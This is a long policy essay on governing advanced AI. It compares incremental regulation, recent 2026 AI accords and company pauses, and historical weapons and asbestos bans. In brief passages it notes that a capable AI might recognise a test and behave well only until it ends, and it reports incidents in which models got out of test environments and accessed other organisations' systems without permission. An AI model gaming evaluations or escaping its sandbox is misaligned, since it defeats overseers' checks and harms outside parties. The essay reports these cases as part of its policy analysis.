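A placebo and a small win can look identical when announced. Observers can tell them apart later by whether anyone had to change what they were doing and whether outsiders could check. A measure can also change from one to the other. For example, the Drugs Tsar post might have become useful if a later government had given its holder control of a budget.

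### When mistakes are too serious to learn from

Trial and error is useful only if people survive the errors and can reverse them. Lindblom's administrator can lower interest rates again if raising them was a mistake. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be left to correct a serious mistake with superintelligence.

Even with less extreme technologies, officials may learn too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a government needs enough knowledge of a danger to choose a response and enough control to carry it out. Having both at once is often difficult, because a new technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it does. By the time the harm is clear, companies and their customers may depend on it. According to the article, governments have done better when they understood how a danger works, even if the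 technology was new. That is discouraging for AI, since researchers understand little of what happens inside the systems they train.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse give the most detailed answer in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), which examines how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They began by assuming that American regulators had done a terrible job. They found plenty to criticise, but the process was more sensible than they had expected, and no catastrophe had occurred by then.

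They agreed that ordinary trial and error was too dangerous for such technologies, because some errors affect the whole planet or last for centuries, and others take a long time to notice. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT, for instance, took about 25 years to accumulate. But they thought governments should "create conditions" in which trial and error becomes safe enough.

In the mid-1970s, after biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, some feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited the most dangerous experiments and ranked the rest by risk, requiring stricter containment for the riskier ones. Researchers then tested some of the worst possibilities. In one test, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria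 were far less infectious than the virus. As evidence of this kind accumulated and ordinary experiments caused no illness, regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

Regulators had assumed the worst about genetic engineering before they had evidence, and then corrected this assumption in steps. But the technology was unusually easy to contain and test. Engineers could not melt down a full-sized nuclear reactor as a test, and one meltdown would have shown only one of the many ways an accident could go. They ran smaller tests instead, including one in Idaho in July 1985 in which they deliberately let a small reactor lose its coolant. Regulators also required wide safety margins, backup systems and strong containment buildings.

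Morone and Woodhouse sorted decisions by how bad an error could be and how easily people would notice it. This simplified version of their scheme uses their examples:

| | People notice errors soon | People notice errors late, or can't tell what caused them |
|---|---|---|
| **People can bear the errors** | Use ordinary trial and error, as with yearly budgets | Run pilot programmes or try several methods at once, as with ways of fighting crime |
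| **Errors could be catastrophic** | Take precautions first, then learn from small errors, as with genetic engineering | No clear strategy; practise in simulations, as pilots do for emergencies |

Superintelligence probably belongs in the bottom right corner, where they admitted they had no good answer. AI developers also run simulations. But a simulated emergency is useful to a pilot because the simulator behaves like a real aircraft, whereas a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

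A government could still follow their advice to create better conditions by keeping AI systems weak enough that people can survive and correct the systems' mistakes. It would have to limit how capable a system developers may build, and it could raise the limit as evidence of safety came in. Incrementalism might therefore have to start with a partial ban, as the rules on genetic engineering did. The limit would be hard to set because nobody knows for certain how capable a system must be before people can no longer correct it.

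The book's evidence is also limited. Morone and Woodhouse looked at five technologies in one country, none of which had yet caused a catastrophe there, and they acknowledged that luck could explain this. In his review of the book, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, William Lowrance pointed out that the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger happened the year the book came out. Chernobyl arguably supports Morone and Woodhouse's advice, since its reactor lacked the kind of containment building that American regulators required.

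They found that the United States was taking no precautions against global warming, and thought it might need to be more cautious. The economy depended on fossil fuels, and the worst harm seemed at least half a century away. Governments could likewise fail to take precautions against AI if people come to rely on it before they see serious harm.

### The White House Accord

In late 2026, governments and companies adopted or proposed several AI measures that were far less restrictive than the prohibition bills introduced that year. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. The title is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

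*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults.

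None of this legally binds the companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The same article reports that internal controls and outside audits were already in draft state and federal rules, so the companies may have promised things they expected to have to do anyway.

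The accord originally had no dates. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to *aim* for a board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

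The signatories and officials disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Zachary Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If officials share Sacks's view and do nothing more, the accord could work as a placebo even if every company keeps its promises.

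It will plausibly do some good. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Companies can learn from errors like these, which people survived and noticed fairly soon, and an auditor might find weak controls before the next one. But an auditor can only check controls against some standard, and no existing standard would show that a superintelligent system is safe.

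It is too early to call the accord a small win or a placebo. Anyone will be able to see in January whether the companies hired auditors, but it will take longer to find out whether an auditor can make a company change a practice it wants to keep.

### The Manchester Compact and a British AI bill

The British government acted after its own experts told it that nobody had a solution. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) quotes a 29 November letter from the heads of the government's AI Security Institute to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They wrote that there were "no known methods" to ensure that an AI model always does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

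Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue in 2027 when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would ask for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The letter may not have been his only reason. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) notes that he also spoke of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

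No country has agreed to the compact yet, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. The compact's effect would depend on how governments interpreted its main principle, that humans must always keep control. If nobody knows how to guarantee control of a system more capable than humans, governments that took the principle literally would have to stop companies from building one. Governments could also endorse the principle without changing anything, by treating companies' existing safety measures as sufficient. The principle may attract signatures partly because it allows both interpretations.

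Britain could also pass its own law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. An act of Parliament would bind companies operating in Britain, but the government doesn't have to follow the committee's recommendation. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

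Lindblom might have preferred to start with a national law, which is a smaller step than an agreement among the G20 and which Parliament could amend after seeing how it worked. Burnham's order is defensible, since most of the leading companies are American and a strict British law might only persuade them to sell elsewhere. But a modest law requiring companies to report incidents would carry little of that risk, and it would give Britain some experience to share with other governments in 2027. The government has not yet acted on the committee's proposal, so it is not yet either a small win or a placebo.

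### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

Two companies also announced measures on 30 November. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

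Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce any of this, and the company could change its mind. The delay is still close to what Weick calls a small win, because it is concrete, has a definite end, and requires the company to give something up. It is less clear whether the delay is even moderately important. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It may matter more as an example to other companies, if any follow it.

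OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a larger proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. This resembles Morone and Woodhouse's advice because it would keep systems below a certain level while people learn and would make developers prove that going further is safe.

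OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* pieces, and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the piece that really came next at each point, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that no model could go below until its developer had shown adequate safeguards.

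A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would give regulators a number to check, much as the Clean Air Act let them measure a car's exhaust. But exhaust is itself harmful, while skill at predicting text is only loosely related to danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks), which can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text.

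OpenAI's proposal binds nobody, including OpenAI, until the companies agree on a measure, a first limit and what counts as an adequate safeguard. It is too early to judge, though Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

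## When has the judgment that a technology cannot be made safe or humane led to a ban?

The limits OpenAI proposed would let a company go further once it had adequate safeguards. Governments have sometimes banned a technology outright, usually a weapon, instead of waiting for safeguards. In most of these cases somebody offered a technical solution, such as a mine that blows itself up after a month. Whether a ban followed depended partly on whether governments accepted that solution.

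### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate with them. The United States had a stockpile until President Nixon gave it up in November 1969. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics.

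American weapons scientists had already tried to make biological weapons more controllable. They mostly chose agents that rarely spread from person to person, such as anthrax, and included some that would usually make soldiers ill for a week or two without killing them. Supporters called using these milder agents more humane than bombing. Officials also considered keeping toxins that chemists could make without growing bacteria, but Nixon renounced those too in February 1970.

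Safety was not the only reason. The weapons may have been more useful than officials later implied, since trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a few aircraft could infect people across a huge area. But the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap way of killing as many people.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban has to depend on purpose because vaccine makers also grow dangerous germs, sometimes in the same kind of tank. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

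The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and was largely hidden in a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders could not prove otherwise until a senior scientist defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial secrets.

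Almost every country has joined the treaty, and no government openly claims a right to these weapons. But one of the treaty's founding members secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for almost two decades.

### Blinding lasers

Doctors can't repair a retina that a laser has burned. By the early 1990s, several armies were developing portable lasers that could blind a soldier from more than a kilometre away, and in 1995 a Chinese company offered one for sale. Sweden, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that blinding soldiers permanently was crueller than fighting required. Defenders of the lasers replied that it was better to blind soldiers than to kill them.

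The obvious technical solution was a weaker laser that dazzles people for a few seconds, but a beam that dazzles at long range may burn the eyes of someone who is nearby or looking through binoculars.

Governments accepted it anyway. The protocol they adopted in October 1995 bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 on an ordinary eye chart with both eyes open. Dazzlers remain legal, as do lasers that measure distance or damage enemy sensors, even if they accidentally blind someone. The protocol doesn't ban manufacture or provide for inspections.

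Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers since, which makes this the best-known case of governments banning a weapon before armies relied on it. It is hard to say how much the protocol contributed to the lack of widespread use. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same month, but armies had other ways to stop an enemy and may never have wanted such lasers much.

### Anti-personnel mines

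A landmine explodes when somebody steps on it, whether a soldier during the war or a farmer 20 years later. In the mid-1990s governments discussed this problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that also covers blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

They agreed on a technical solution. Under rules adopted in May 1996, armies could go on using long-lived mines inside fenced and guarded areas, but mines elsewhere had to destroy themselves. No more than 10 percent could fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. If *q* is the share of leftover mines that the backup may fail to disable, then

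$$0.10 \times q \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 0.01$$

An army that scattered 10,000 such mines could leave up to 1,000 unexploded after a month, but no more than ten could still be working after four months. This was a big improvement on mines that last for decades, though countries could take up to nine years to comply.

Campaigners thought self-destructing mines were an inadequate solution. While such a mine is active, a child can set it off just as a soldier can, and people who clear minefields have to treat every unexploded mine as live. Poorer armies were also unlikely to give up their old mines while rich ones kept expensive new models.

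Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, took the landmine issue out of the UN talks. In October 1996 he hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and invited them to come back in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States wanted exceptions for Korea and for self-destructing mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused, so the United States did not join the 122 countries that signed in December 1997.

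The Ottawa treaty forbids members "under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. They can't exempt themselves from any part of the treaty.

The mines did not change between 1996 and 1997. Governments rejected a technical solution they had accepted nineteen months earlier because those that wanted a ban no longer needed the others' consent. The judgment that nobody could make the mines safe enough was therefore partly a decision about who would set the standard.

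The treaty has had large effects. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield. The number of countries with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Even the United States, which never joined, largely followed the treaty's rules for years. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred banned ones only to Ukraine, in 2024.

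Mines and leftover explosives still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The highest totals were in Myanmar, which has not joined the treaty, and in Syria, where people were returning to homes among mines that fighters had left behind. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines that year.

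### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some don't explode when they land and then act like mines. The usual solution was again a self-destruct device, and some manufacturers claimed that only about 1 percent of their submunitions would fail.

The exact failure rate matters because a single attack can release thousands of submunitions. An American M26 rocket carried 644, and a launcher could fire twelve rockets at once, for a total of 7,728. A failure rate of 1 percent would leave about 77 unexploded, while 10 percent would leave about 773. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, found that around 10 percent of submunitions failed to explode on impact and that a quarter of the self-destructing ones did not work as intended.

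Several governments wanted exemptions for their own models during the negotiations. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners challenged them to prove that any particular model was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does contain an exemption, but a very narrow one. A weapon falls outside the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

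- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct device.
- Each also has an electronic feature that disables it if that device fails.

A German artillery shell with two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles qualifies, while the M26 meets none of the criteria. Governments accepted a technical solution here, but it had to change how the weapon works as well as how often it fails.

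Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), a report by ICBL-CMC, the coalition that campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. The ICRC says members have destroyed over a million of the weapons.

The treaty has restrained its members much more than the countries most likely to fight a large war. The United States did not join, but promised in 2008 that after 2018 it would use only models with a failure rate of 1 percent or less. In 2017, with too few such weapons available, the Pentagon dropped the deadline. Between July 2023 and October 2024 it announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, Human Rights Watch (2025) reports. Russia and Ukraine, also non-members, have both used the weapons in the war. Cluster munitions killed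 or injured 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, the second-highest yearly total on record, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026). At least 927 of them were in Ukraine, Mines Action Canada says.

### Asbestos and "controlled use"

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that builders once used in roofs, pipes and insulation. Its dust causes lung disease and cancer, often decades after someone inhales it, and scientists have found no safe level of exposure.

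Producers responded by proposing "controlled use". They would give up the most dangerous types of asbestos, bind the remaining type, chrysotile, in cement, and protect workers with ventilation, masks and dust limits. An international labour convention largely adopted this approach in 1986, and Canada, then a large exporter, promoted it abroad.

France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization that controlled use would have been enough. The WTO ruled for France in 2001. A well-run factory might be able to control its dust, but a plumber who drills into an old wall may not know that it contains asbestos. Controls that worked under supervision were not a solution for the whole country, because they depended on everyone who might handle the material.

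About 70 countries have banned asbestos, including Canada in 2018, and world production has fallen by roughly three-quarters since the late 1970s. Manufacturers could replace asbestos with other fibres, much as chemical companies replaced CFCs. A country can also protect its own builders from asbestos without waiting for other countries to act, but it can't protect its people from most weapons that way.

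International rules have been harder to agree on. Since 2006 a few countries, notably Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked proposals to add chrysotile to a treaty that also works by consensus. Adding it would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent. In the United States, a court overturned most of a ban in 1991 because regulators had not shown that milder measures would fail, and chrysotile remained legal there until 2024.

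### Countries that changed their minds

A ban can also weaken after decades of success. On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five are on or near Russia's borders, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News.

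These states explained their decision by pointing to Russia, and did not argue that mines had become safer. Russia had never joined the treaty and was already using mines, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, these states thought they might need mines too. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making them again.

Leaving the mine treaty takes six months, and a country at war can't leave until the war is over. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this, but they had no way to enforce the treaty.

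The technical solution that the Ottawa negotiators rejected, mines that stop working after a set time, has also come back. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders that they could decide where and when to use these "non-persistent" mines. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) describes a three-year contract, signed in September 2025, under which Israel will make new cluster munitions for the Pentagon and send them to the United States.

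These exits are serious, but so far only Russia's neighbours have left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined the mine treaty, which still has 162 members.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. People who want to ban them argue that a machine can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, or that letting a machine decide whom to attack is wrong however accurate it is. Better software might resolve the concern about reliability, but it could not resolve the moral objection. The United States has argued since 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths by making weapons more precise.

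Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention that produced the 1996 mine rules, where decisions still require consensus. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons.

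*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how governments weakened the proposal. The account is detailed but not neutral, because the newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. On the last night, the planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Under the text at around two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" the instrument, and it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three governments had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

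A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide later whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists called it "watered-down".

Supporters could now write a treaty in another forum, as Axworthy did. But a treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the main developers of autonomous weapons. It might still create a stigma that influenced them, as the stigma from the mine treaty influenced the United States for a time.

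### What the lasting bans had in common

A list of bans needs to include failures, because it is easy to find flattering explanations for successes alone. In 1899 many governments promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres and argued that no shells were involved, and soon both sides were firing gas shells as well. Many governments called napalm inhumane in the 1970s, but the rules of 1980 only restricted where armies could use it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

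| Ban | Value to possible users | Substitutes | Definition | Routine inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Untested, then high | Few | Clear, with a loophole | No | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Depends on purpose | No | Almost universal, with a huge Soviet violation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Guns and dazzlers | Clear | No | No widespread use documented |
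| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | Sensors, artillery, anti-vehicle mines | Clear | No | Stocks much smaller, five exits |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Moderate to high | Guided weapons with one warhead | Clear and technical | No | Members disarmed, heavy use by others |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Very high | None | Clear | Yes | No nuclear-armed member |

Low military value explains the pattern best. Countries gave up blinding lasers easily, and those that expected to fight large wars mostly kept cluster munitions. Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty when mines became more valuable to them. But people often judge a weapon's value after they know whether armies kept it, so this explanation is partly circular. Campaigners also helped to lower the apparent value of mines. Armies had used them for more than a century before the Red Cross argued in a 1996 study that they had rarely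 made much difference to the outcome of a war.

A weapons ban can apparently achieve a great deal without routine inspections, as the mine treaty has. Inspections matter more when cheating is both tempting and easy to hide. A secret stock of mines would give a country little advantage, but the Soviet leadership evidently thought a secret biological arsenal was worth the risk.

Clear definitions help other members notice violations, and the German argument about cylinders shows what a gap in a definition can permit. Stigma probably matters too, and Human Rights Watch considers it the greatest achievement of the cluster munitions treaty. But researchers mostly infer stigma from the fact that countries avoid a weapon, so stigma can't also be independent evidence of why they avoid it.

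The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main exception to the rule about low value. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The treaty relies on inspections and gives members access to civilian nuclear technology. American and Soviet protection also reduced many allies' need for a bomb. However, the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Governments can limit a very valuable technology, but doing so has taken far more than declaring it unacceptable.

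### The case for comparing superintelligence with these weapons

If Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy are right, superintelligence resembles the biological weapons that Nixon described, because its owner could not control the consequences. A general who accepted this would see little military value in it, which is the condition that best explains past bans. But superintelligence looks extremely valuable to anyone who expects to control it.

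The comparison with blinding lasers is also encouraging. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no army has trained with it and no existing business would have to close if it were banned. Less capable AI could still provide some of what people might want from superintelligence, such as new medicines or better software.

Governments have also written workable definitions of things that are hard to define in principle. Nobody can say exactly how many unexploded bombs are too many, so the cluster munitions treaty uses weights and numbers that an inspector can check. The limits on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty serve the same purpose. They would sometimes be too strict or too loose, as is the cluster munitions treaty's rule that a legal submunition must weigh more than four kilograms.

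The asbestos case suggests why a government might reject controlled use of superintelligence even if a careful laboratory could use it safely. The safety of asbestos depended on every plumber who worked with it. Similarly, a trained AI system is a set of files that people can copy or steal, so its safety would depend on every company and government that ever held them.

Finally, campaigners against cluster munitions persuaded governments that manufacturers should have to prove their weapons safe, so the campaigners did not have to prove that a safe version was impossible. A government could likewise require AI developers to prove their systems safe without deciding whether alignment is hopeless.

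### The case against the comparison

Governments that banned landmines and blinding lasers knew what harm these weapons cause. Surgeons had treated people who lost legs to mines, and everyone understands what blindness is. But experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous and whether alignment can be solved in time. An official who thinks alignment will probably work may see superintelligence as the most valuable technology in history, and attempts to ban valuable weapons have a poor record.

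The bans also differ in how many countries have to take part. Every country that gives up mines makes some people safer, whatever the others do. A single country that built an uncontrollable superintelligent system could endanger everyone. Suppose five countries were able to build one, and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise for ten years. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would do so is

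$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A mine treaty with the same five members would still deliver about 90 percent of its benefits on average. Better inspections or a shared belief that the danger was real could make each country more likely to comply. But an AI treaty that left out the United States or China, as the mine treaty does, would not work.

The Soviet programme is a worrying precedent for the same reason. The world survived almost two decades of cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, but it might not survive one successful violation of an AI treaty. Biopreparat could hide its weapons work because germs also have peaceful uses. Forbidden AI training could be hidden in a similar way, because the chips and much of the work would look the same as in permitted training. Large data centres are easier to find than fermentation tanks, though, which would help inspectors as long as dangerous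 training still needs them.

The talks on autonomous weapons are discouraging too. Governments have discussed these weapons for twelve years without agreeing even to negotiate binding rules, although the weapons are narrower than superintelligence and easier to picture. However, an autonomous weapon is useful to an army that doesn't mind the risk to civilians, so Russia and the United States have an obvious reason to resist such rules. They would have less reason to protect a technology they believed would kill their own people.

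Withdrawal from an AI treaty would also be more dangerous. Five countries could leave the mine treaty on six months' notice without undoing what the other members had achieved. If one country capable of building the banned AI gave the same notice, the others would have six months to change its mind, agree to stop it by force, or decide whether to start building it too.

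## What did policymakers do after the 2023 letter asking for a pause?

In March 2023 thousands of people, including some of the best-known AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, a far smaller request than a permanent ban. Governments took many actions on AI over the next eight months, but none ordered a pause.

### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and observed by every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. During the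 pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would check that the labs followed them.

The signatories asked for a pause mainly because companies were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They thought unelected technology executives should not decide alone whether to take that risk. They treated alignment as unsolved but not hopeless, since they expected that people could enjoy "a flourishing future with AI" and asked for public money for safety research.

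The letter's signatories also asked for longer-term measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm. The letter can therefore show what happens when campaigners offer one drastic remedy alongside several milder ones, but not how officials treat a problem that experts call hopeless.

The proposal for a pause lacked detail. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in training, but gave no figure. The institute conceded that the longer-term measures would take more than six months. It published fuller policy recommendations on 12 April.

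Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, advised on the letter, and Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Some early signatures were fake, which the institute blamed on a leak before publication. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

### Why people signed

Few early signatories seem to have expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope that the labs would stop for six months. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

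Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued the public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs than about extinction. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to be cautious.

Only about a quarter of the early signatories contacted took part, and they answered weeks after the letter came out, when they could easily say they had never expected a pause. If their answers are typical, though, the letter achieved much of what its early signatories wanted by leading to hearings, even without a pause.

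### The first official replies

On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she referred to a "blueprint" for AI that the administration had published the previous October, and did not say whether President Biden would urge Congress to regulate AI. The same reporter quoted a MIRI researcher's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. The Independent reports that Jean-Pierre and several others in the room laughed, though she also remarked on the reporter's delivery.

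Biden held a meeting on AI on 4 April. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), his position was that companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them. He also wanted Congress to pass a privacy law.

Later that month, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act published an open letter. They shared some of the concerns in the institute's letter and disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", but agreed with its "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention". This allowed them to endorse the letter's message while leaving out the pause. One of them, Dragoș Tudorache, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*.

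The twelve called for a global summit and promised rules for foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many purposes. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 contains such rules.

### The Senate hearing

A US Senate subcommittee discussed the pause on 16 May 2023, for only a few minutes of an almost three-hour hearing. The letter came up near the end, when Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported a moratorium on "any further AI development" (official record: Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

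Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying the letter covered only systems like GPT-5. But Marcus had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He preferred a moratorium on releasing a system without outside review if it would reach about 100 million people.

Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety tests and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length, and asked what would happen when the six months ended. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical.

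Two senators then rejected a pause. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that adversaries would carry on and compared pausing to "sticking our head in the sand". Cory Booker said there would be no pause because nobody could enforce one, and Marcus agreed.

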